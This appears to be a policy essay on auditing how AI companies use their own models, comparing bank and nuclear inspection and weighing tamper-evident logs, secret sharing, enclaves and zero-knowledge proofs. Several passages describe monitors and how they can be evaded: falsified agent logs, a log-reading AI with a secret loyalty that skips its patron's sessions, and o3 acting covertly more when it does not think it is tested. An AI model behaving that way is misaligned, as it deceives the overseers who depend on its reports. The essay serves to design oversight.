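The best number of auditors depends on the kind of information they see. Several auditors are safer for a warning, such as the fact that only three people can use a company's strongest model, while one is safer for an unrepaired security flaw. Forethought's recommendation to inform several trusted actors about AI use therefore makes more sense for warnings than for flaws.

### Banks with two supervisors

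American bank supervision is a rare case in which two bodies judge the same company by the same rules. State-chartered banks answer to a state supervisor and to a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, led the two to take turns examining each bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. Because the turns follow a schedule, neither supervisor should systematically arrive when the bank is in worse health.

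*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare them. Each examination ends in a rating based on the bank's capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and exposure to market risk. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at banks with less than $10 billion in assets, excluding those with the worst ratings.

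Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who reversed some of the effect by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, which probably leaves the most room for judgement. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital against losses. Some began to improve their figures as the federal examiners' turn approached.

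State supervisors were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that supervisors were lenient because they hoped for bank jobs. The leniency therefore did not seem to come from corruption, and rewards like those in the collusion model would not have prevented it. An auditor that depended on one region's economy might go easy on an AI company that employed many people there, even if nobody offered it anything.

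States with more lenient supervisors also had more bank failures, and more of their banks did not repay government aid from the financial crisis. A weak local economy could explain both the leniency and the failures, so this does not prove that leniency caused the failures. The 2013 manuscript of *Inconsistent Regulators* says that the inconsistency harms regulation, but the published version says only that it may. The manuscript also reports that a bank was more likely to fail later if its own state and federal ratings had been further apart, which is harder to explain by the state's economy.

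Taking turns could in theory be efficient, with a lighter state examination between more thorough federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues doubt this, because the state supervisors actively reversed federal downgrades and were most lenient in bad times, when thorough examinations mattered most. They also found that supervision was stricter before the rotation began, when both supervisors examined a bank in every period, because the tougher one was never away.

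If the purpose of having several AI auditors is to prevent a cover-up, they should inspect at the same time. If they alternated every six months, an executive could run a private project during the lenient auditor's turn and finish it before the stricter auditor came back.

### Choosing a regulator

Rotation limited a bank's ability to choose its examiner, but a bank could still choose which agencies supervised it by choosing its legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its charter and moved from the regulator of national banks to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had a reputation for leniency. The OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, so it gained revenue from each firm that joined. Agarwal and colleagues also found that banks' decisions to enter or move to a state were related to how lenient that state's supervisors were compared with federal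 ones.

The OTS was also the main supervisor of Washington Mutual, whose collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history. The FDIC had a supporting role and disagreed with the more lenient OTS about how to deal with the bank. A congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by the two agencies' inconsistent oversight. Congress abolished the OTS after the crisis.

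One argument for letting companies choose their auditor is that a firm able to change its regulator has some protection against an official who bullies it. Supporters of America's mixed system also say that competition limits political interference. AI companies might need that protection if an auditor's director threatened executives with what was in their logs. It would be safer to let a company request a new auditor but have someone else choose the replacement, preferably at random, so that the company couldn't pick a friendly one.

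### Paired nuclear inspectors

Nuclear inspection is closer to full duplication. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In the European Union it works alongside inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear body. In Argentina and Brazil it works with a joint agency they set up in 1991, after years of nuclear rivalry. That agency sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants.

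In both cases the inspectorates share some equipment and try to avoid repeating every task, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. The regional inspectorate answers to the countries it inspects, while the IAEA answers to a much larger group of countries that would want to know about a secret weapons programme. An Argentine government that won over the regional agency would still have to deceive the IAEA.

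Sharing equipment saves money, but a faulty or doctored camera could mislead both bodies. Neither pair has publicly exposed a hidden weapons programme, so it is unclear how well pairing would work against a determined cheat. The countries also accepted inspection, whereas an executive planning a coup would try to defeat it. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh material, which is easier than judging the purpose of a research project.

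### Three ways to divide the work

Several AI auditors could each take one company, each take one subject at every company, or all inspect everything.

| Division | What it takes to hide a secret project | View across companies | What a leak at one auditor exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By company | Capturing that company's auditor | Only if the auditors pool their information | One company's secrets |
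| By subject | Often, capturing only the auditor that reads usage logs | Good within each subject | One kind of secret from every company |
| Full duplication | Capturing or deceiving every auditor | Every auditor has it | Every company's secrets |

If each auditor has a 20% chance of being captured, any one company has a 20% chance of having a captured auditor, whether it has its own auditor or shares one with all the others. Separate auditors limit the harm, because one captured auditor cannot cover up misconduct everywhere or compare all the companies for its own advantage. But with five companies and unrelated failures, the chance that at least one company has a captured auditor rises from 20% to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

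Dividing the work by subject makes the best use of specialists, since testing a model for hidden objectives takes different skills from checking computer security. But a problem can go unchecked when it doesn't clearly belong to one auditor's subject. OpenAI's four assessors divide the work in roughly this way, and none of them covers what people at the company use its models for. A security auditor might notice that three people had switched off a model's monitoring and assume that another auditor had checked why.

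Full duplication, in which every auditor inspects every company, offers the most protection against a cover-up but needs the most staff. If a thorough inspection takes 20 evaluators at each of five companies, one auditor needs 100 people and three need 300, which may be more than the field can supply. Thieves would also have three places from which to steal every company's secrets.

The auditors could instead duplicate only the records most useful for spotting a bid for power. Every auditor would receive the list of people who can use each company's strongest model, how much computing power they use and any monitoring they have switched off. Specialists would keep the details of training methods and security flaws. An executive with sole access to a model would then have to silence every auditor, and a thief who broke into one auditor's systems would find few technical secrets.

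These records would still come from the company, so false records would fool all the auditors at once. At least one auditor should get its figures from another source, such as the data centre's record of how much computing power each project used. If the company's records showed a small project and the data centre's showed a huge one, the auditors would know to investigate that project, even if they could not yet tell which record was wrong.

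## Can an auditor check internal use without seeing all of it?

An auditor can partly check internal use without seeing all of it. For example, an auditor could learn how many people used a company's strongest model last month without reading what they asked it to do. In August 2026, outside testers used one of the methods for this on a Google model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. But these methods work only on the records a company supplies, so they cannot find a session that nobody recorded. They also suit questions that an auditor can write down in advance, but an investigator may not know what to ask until something looks odd.

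### Agreed questions and narrow answers

An auditor could ask each company whether any of its most capable models had fewer than ten users in March. A yes would justify an investigation, but a spy who stole the answer would learn little about how the company trains its models. The auditor also needs to keep its searches secret from the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. They write about tests of models, but the same aim applies to usage logs.

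Narrow answers can still reveal more than anyone intended. An auditor who learns that 12 people used a model in March, and that 11 people other than the chief executive did, can work out that the chief executive used it too. Whoever approves the auditor's questions would have to consider them together.

| Method | What it can show | What it hides | What the auditor must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
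| Chained hashes | Nobody has changed the log since a given time | The log's contents | That the company recorded every session truthfully |
| Secret sharing | Nothing about the log itself, but it controls who can open it | The log, until enough key-holders agree | Most of the key-holders |
| Hardware enclave | An agreed program produced the answer | Everything except the answer | The chip maker, the program and the log |
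| Zero-knowledge proof | A precise statement about the log is true | Everything except the statement | The proof software and the log |

### Chained hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a chained log, in which each entry's hash is calculated from both the event and the previous entry's hash.

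Suppose entry 500 records that an engineer ran an unreleased model on Tuesday. If someone changes the engineer's name on Thursday, the hash of entry 500 changes, and so do all the later ones. An auditor who received the latest hash on Tuesday night will find a mismatch when it recalculates the chain. The auditor has to keep its own copy of that hash, or the company could rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain. A hash reveals nothing useful about the sessions, so an auditor could collect one from every company each night without building up a store of secrets. *Right to History* (2026) reports that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof.

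A log's chain can verify even when the log omits the session that matters. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an AI agent sends two emails, both with permission. In the other, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of its log. The logs are identical and both chains verify, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which history took place. Signatures don't help, because they also cover only the entries in the log.

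An auditor can find omissions in a log by comparing it with a second record that the audited party does not write. In an invented example from Zhao, a signed log shows three emails with attachments, while the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor now knows that the log omits an email, but can't tell who sent it because the agent shares its account with staff.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on real software. The program that runs an AI agent usually also writes the record of what the agent did. They made one such program falsify its records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The program's own hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, but a ledger kept outside the program exposed every falsehood. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, comparing records with the ledger caught 64 of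 66 alterations. The check for invented or changed material raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Gaps in the records can also have innocent causes. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent, a widely used program, left some of the model's actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had tampered with it. An auditor who treated every gap as a cover-up would accuse many honest engineers.

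This remedy is harder to apply inside an AI company. Dai and colleagues guarded against a dishonest operator by comparing their ledger with the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls. When a company uses its own model, it is both operator and provider, so no outsider has such a copy. The data centre's records of computing power would show a large training run, but probably not five short conversations.

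### Secret sharing

A company could encrypt its full log so that nobody could read it until there was a good reason. Whoever held the key would then have much of the power of a central auditor. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to split a key among several people so that a chosen number of them must cooperate to rebuild it.

Suppose the auditor, a court, legislators from the governing party, legislators from the opposition and a university each hold a piece of the log's key, and any three can open the log. The company's software turns the key into a number, say 7, and picks a random curve that starts there, such as 7 + 2x + x². The five pieces are the curve's heights at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Only one curve of this type passes through any three of these points, so three holders can work out the curve and read the key from its height at x = 0.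 Two holders can't, because for every possible key, some curve of this type passes through both their points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that keeps all the possible keys equally likely.

Secret-sharing schemes are already in use. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* describes one in which any five of seven people can rebuild the master key that helps secure the internet's domain names.

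If opening the log takes three of the five pieces, it can still be opened after two holders lose theirs, and a thief who steals two can't open it. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of being captured, the chance that at least three are captured is about 6%. Three captured holders could open the log improperly or refuse to open it when they should. As with separate auditors, the risk would be much higher if one president controlled three of the holders.

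Anyone who sees the rebuilt key could copy it. Shamir's example of signing company cheques avoids this with a device that rebuilds the key, uses it once and destroys it. A separate key for each company and month would also limit what each rebuilt key could expose. Shamir adds that the holders can receive new pieces of the same key from time to time, so that a thief can't combine old pieces with new ones.

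### Enclaves and the OpenMined test

Secret sharing controls who can open a log, but whoever opens it can read all of it. An auditor can instead use a hardware enclave to get an answer from the log without reading it. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, using a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The company and the auditor can check that hash before sending any data, to confirm that only the program they agreed on will handle it. The company could then send its log and the auditor a list of names, and the program would return only the number of matches.

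*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 test of this technology. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, ran it with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. In place of real secrets, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, and the institute hosted five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 71 seconds to move the data and run the model. Most of the rest was spent writing and approving the evaluation, even though everybody was on the same call.

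The test showed that two organisations could agree on a program and run it together. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the test could not show that either would trust an enclave with something valuable.

Google went further in August 2026, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced. Two outside testers, the nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, ran private questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model well behind Google's best. This time both the model and the questions were real secrets.

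However, the testers still had to trust Google a lot. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an enclave is secure as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not work together to break it. In this test, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Its services also verified the chip's signature, and the testers could not inspect all the code that ran the model. AVERI knowingly accepted the uninspected code. Accepting it is reasonable when a cooperative company wants to protect test questions, but much less so when an auditor suspects the company's chief executive.

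Large models would also need many linked chips, and the 2024 test report warns that the timing of messages between chips might leak secrets. One machine could count the users in a log, so enclaves may be ready for usage logs before they are ready for the largest models. Enclaves could also be used to check that staff are using the same model the auditor tested. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that lets users make this kind of check.

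An enclave could also stop a company's security staff from seeing what evaluators look up, as they can during onsite inspection. Trask and colleagues propose a design in which each side can hide parts of its program, provided the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. An auditor could hide the names it was searching for. But both sides must approve the program, so a company could still refuse an awkward question.

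### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Anna can convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two balls differ in colour without telling him which is red. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the balls looked the same to Anna, she would guess right only half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers are convincing, and Ben still doesn't know which ball is red.

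A company could use a mathematical version of this on its log. It would first give the auditor a hash of the log, which would prevent the company from changing the entries later. Its software would then produce a proof that, for example, every session with the strongest model came from an account on an approved list. The auditor could check the proof without seeing the sessions or the list, and without trusting a chip maker.

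The main practical limit is computing power, because producing a proof normally takes far more of it than the calculation being proved. Checking accounts against a list is a simple calculation, so proving it should be practical. Training a frontier model takes so much calculation that proving a company did it as described is still impractical. The statement to be proved also has to be precise. Software can prove that nobody outside the list used a model, but not that the people on the list used it for good reasons. And if the log is false, even a mathematically valid proof about it gives the auditor no information about what happened.

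### Reading a random sample

An auditor could also protect privacy by reading only a few randomly chosen sessions. If the company must give the auditor the log's latest hash before the sessions are chosen, it can't alter them afterwards without detection.

Suppose a company records 10 million sessions in a month and the auditor reads a random 1% of them, or 100,000. Each improper session then has a 99% chance of being missed. If there are 300 improper sessions, the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but if there are only five, the chance is about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

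To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the auditor would have to read about 45% of the log, or 4.5 million sessions. That assumes readers recognise every improper session they read. If they notice only half, the chance of catching at least one of the 300 with a 1% sample falls from 95% to 78%.

Staff who routinely switch off monitoring might well produce 300 improper sessions in a month, but an executive planning to plant a secret loyalty might need only a handful. If the executive held five improper sessions a month, a 1% sample would have only a 45% chance of finding at least one within a year.

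A targeted search requires much less reading. Suppose 2,000 of the logged sessions used a model with fewer than ten users, and all five improper sessions are among them. Reading 900 of those 2,000 gives the same 95% chance of finding at least one improper session as reading 4.5 million sessions at random. But the auditor needs to know who used which model in every session at the company, and needs the right to open sessions that look suspicious. Searching for rare, serious misuse therefore requires wider access than searching for common faults. A small random sample is still worth keeping, because a targeted search finds only the kinds of misuse that somebody thought to look for.

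### AI systems that read everything

An AI system could read all 10 million monthly sessions and show people only the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless sessions, staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms a month, and 99.9% of the log would stay private. If it wrongly flagged 5%, they would receive 500,000 and would probably stop reading them carefully. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI in a similar way, to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to share directly.

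A test by Dai and colleagues gives some evidence of how well such a system would read records. They altered some records in one place each and gave them to three AI models, along with unaltered ones.

| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Panels of three people (majority verdict) | 37% | 10% |

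Spotting an altered record is a different task from recognising misuse, and newer models may do better at both. But an auditor would face the same trade-off, because a reader that misses less will usually raise more false alarms. The models also often wrongly reported that something other than the agent's own words supported their answers, so staff would need to check the original session before accusing anyone.

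A secret loyalty in the reading system would be harder to deal with than ordinary mistakes. The system could review 9,999,995 sessions very well and deliberately fail to flag the five that belonged to whoever it was loyal to. Staff who reread a random 1% of the unflagged sessions would soon notice a careless system, but would have only about a 5% chance of finding any of those five. Dai and colleagues did not test reading systems with secret loyalties.

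Using two AI models from different developers to read the log would be safer than using one, if staff saw every session that either model flagged. The auditor could run both models inside a secure enclave so that neither developer received the log. It could also plant fake sessions of misuse under senior executives' names, because a disloyal model might report misuse by everyone except the person it served. These checks would help little if both models had learned the same loyalty from shared training data, or if the auditor's own director chose what they should ignore.

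### How much access do audits need?

To find a secret loyalty, an auditor would need access to the model as well as the log. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model requests and read its answers. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) found that most outside evaluations used black-box access. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, had already argued against relying on it.

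Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) adds a newer reason: models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. When researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such thoughts, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only read the model's answers could not have run this experiment.

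Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found internal signs that its Mythos Preview model suspected a test in 6.5% of cases, but the suspicion appeared in the model's text in only 0.8%. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to be able to see internal activity, retrain models, and test versions with fewer safeguards. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from this access, but the o3 result is good evidence that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is.

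Goyal and colleagues show that how much access an auditor needs depends on the question. They trained small AI systems to carry out three kinds of audit, and varied the access, data and computing power available to them. When the audit measured whether a model treated two groups differently, more data and computing power helped more than more access did. An auditor can find this out by collecting enough of the model's answers.

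Access mattered much more when the developer was cheating. In one task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a question the auditor hadn't asked. An auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance, however much data it had, but seeing the model's internal calculations helped.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given 3,000 conversations and no view of the model's internals averaged 0.90. Those given only 100 conversations and a view of one internal layer averaged 0.92. Seeing more layers added almost nothing, so an auditor might get most of the benefit without seeing the whole model. But detectors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when tested on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. A secret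 loyalty might well be unfamiliar too, so even deep access would not guarantee that an auditor found it.

These experiments involved small classifiers and open models, and none used logs of what people did. Still, they suggest that an auditor can count a model's users without seeing much else, but needs a close look at the model's internals to judge whether it is loyal to one of them. Apollo Research thinks evaluators could do such work in isolated environments that protect a company's secrets. That would keep the model on the company's machines, but it might slow an investigator who has to ask a new question after every answer. If each question took 28 minutes to approve and run, as the single evaluation did in the 2024 enclave test, 200 questions would take 93 hours.

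An auditor could save time by agreeing in advance on when its access would widen. For example, if a company's strongest model had fewer than ten users, the auditor would automatically get their names and permissions. If those looked suspicious, three of the five key-holders could open the sessions, and evaluators could then test the model's internals. The law or contract would have to specify these steps, because an executive with something to hide would object as soon as the auditor got close to finding it. The auditor should also run a few of the deeper checks at random, since a company that falsified its first answer would otherwise never face them.
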